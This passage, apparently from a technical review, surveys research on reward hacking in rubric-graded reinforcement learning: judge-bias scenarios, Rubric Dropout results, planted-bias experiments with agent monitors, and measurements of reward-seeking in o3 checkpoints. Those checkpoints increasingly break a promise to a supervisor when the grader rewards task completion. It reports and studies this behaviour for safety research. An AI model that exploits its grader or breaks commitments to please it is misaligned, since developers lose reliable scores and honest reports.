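The argument is sound when the curves move in opposite directions, but a change in the distance between them is not always a sign of exploitation. For example, suppose one judge has a fixed sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7, and another has 0.95 for both. If the share of good answers falls from 50% to 30%, the first judge's pass rate drops from 60% to 48% and the second's from 50% to 32%. The gap grows from 10 points to 16 without any exploitation. Yang and colleagues sensibly base their conclusion on the directions of the curves, not the size of the gap.

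Opposite directions still don't show which judge's bias changed. The table shows four possible stories about a training run, with all changes in points:

| What happened | True quality | Training grader's bias | Reference judge's bias | Training score | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers improved | +12 | 0 | 0 | +12 | +12 |
| Policy exploited both judges | −3 | +15 | +15 | +12 | +12 |
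| Policy exploited the training grader | −3 | +15 | 0 | +12 | −3 |
| Reference judge disliked the new style | +12 | 0 | −15 | +12 | −3 |

Someone who sees only the last two columns can't tell the top two rows apart, or the bottom two. When the scores diverge, the policy may be exploiting the training grader, or the reference judge may be underrating good answers in a new style. When they rise together, the answers may be better, or the policy may be exploiting a weakness that the grader and the judge share.

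Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a reference judge whose errors change with the policy could produce the same curves, so they also read the answers. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to the science questions ran to the maximum length. This is good evidence that the policy was exploiting the training grader. When both judges share a weakness, nothing in the scores seems wrong, so researchers have no similar reason to check the answers.

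The remedy, also called Rubric Dropout, removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion earns nothing on the steps when that criterion is missing. The method scores all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so they can still be compared.

| Reference score, 8-billion-parameter policy | No dropout | About 50% dropout |
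|---|---|---|
| Medicine, peak | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Science, peak | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Science, average over steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On the science questions, the reference score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The medical gains may be partly luck. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, 50% dropout raised the average medical score from 23.2 to 26.2, but a second run with the same settings scored only 23.1. Most of the other results come from a single run.

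### How a small bias grows

To see a bias grow during training, researchers can plant one themselves. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum:

score = true reward + bias + noise

They define reward hacking as a rise in average bias during training without a rise in average true reward. They had one judge grade answers against the rubric and a second check for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Answers with that feature got a 0.5 bonus. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on the sum of the rubric score and the bonus, and tracked the two separately.

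They tried four features on each of two datasets, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs:

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Step when hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
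| VerInstruct | A particular format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio is calculated from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is above 1 if the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones, and below 1 if it was less common. On both datasets, the policy exploited features with higher odds ratios sooner, probably because training on good answers also makes their features more common, including the one that earns the bonus.

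The delay matters for anyone who tests a grader only before training. If 1% of answers contain self-praise, the bonus raises the average score by 0.005, and a test on those answers would find almost nothing wrong. If 90% contain it, the same grader's bonus raises the average by 0.45. Before training, this flaw is as easy to miss as the one bad spot in the Mirage reward.

The damage also appeared on a separate test, HealthBench. Training without a planted bias raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. However, the experiment can't reveal biases that nobody planted, because Wang and colleagues use the rubric judge's score as the true reward and both of their judges are the same model, Qwen3.5-27B. That model's own biases therefore count as quality, just as a gold model's do.

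They also built an AI agent that looks for hacking in the training logs without seeing the separate scores. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what shortcut the policy has found, and searches for the step at which the shortcut became common. The best version's estimate of that step was off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. Two simpler monitors, which read the policy's reasoning one step at a time, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Comparing answers over time can therefore reveal a shortcut that looks harmless in any single answer.

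### Policies that learn what the grader wants

In these experiments, a policy can exploit a grader it has no information about, because training makes high-scoring habits more common. A more capable model may also learn what its grader rewards and act on that knowledge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and measures it by changing what a model has learned about its grader.

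They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap in the grader's favour is 30 percentage points. The documents have to include someone who disagrees with the grader, because a model told only about the grader might infer that users share its preference.

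The researchers applied this test to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader at later stages, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The results changed much less across stages when the documents set two of those three against each other.

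The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives figures for a test of honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it needs the tool to finish the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, it is the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

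| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

What the documents said about the grader made a difference of 16 points early in training and 78 points late in training.

The test also gave sensible results on models whose habits the researchers already knew. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points in a model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests, and 33 in the same model without that training. The test worked less well on a model trained to please users, which showed a slight gap in the grader's favour on three of four tests. The evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from a single training run and mostly from short, simple tasks, so other models may behave differently.

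If the pattern is common, a grader's error rates before training are weak evidence about the errors that will matter later. An early policy fools the grader mostly by accident, but a late policy whose behaviour depends on what the grader rewards can fool it much more often, even if the grader hasn't changed. A reference judge doesn't fully solve the problem, because the policy may adapt to any test it recognises. When given documents in which the grader rewarded honesty, the late model broke its promise only 9% of the time, less often than the early model, so it would have seemed the more honest of the two to someone who saw only that result.

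Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for reward-seeking at several points during training. For a developer who relies on a learned grader, this means validating the grader again at each stage, on the answers the policy produces at that stage. Some of the test cases should be ones where the grader rewards something the developer doesn't want, because only those cases distinguish a policy that follows the grader from one that does what the developer intended.
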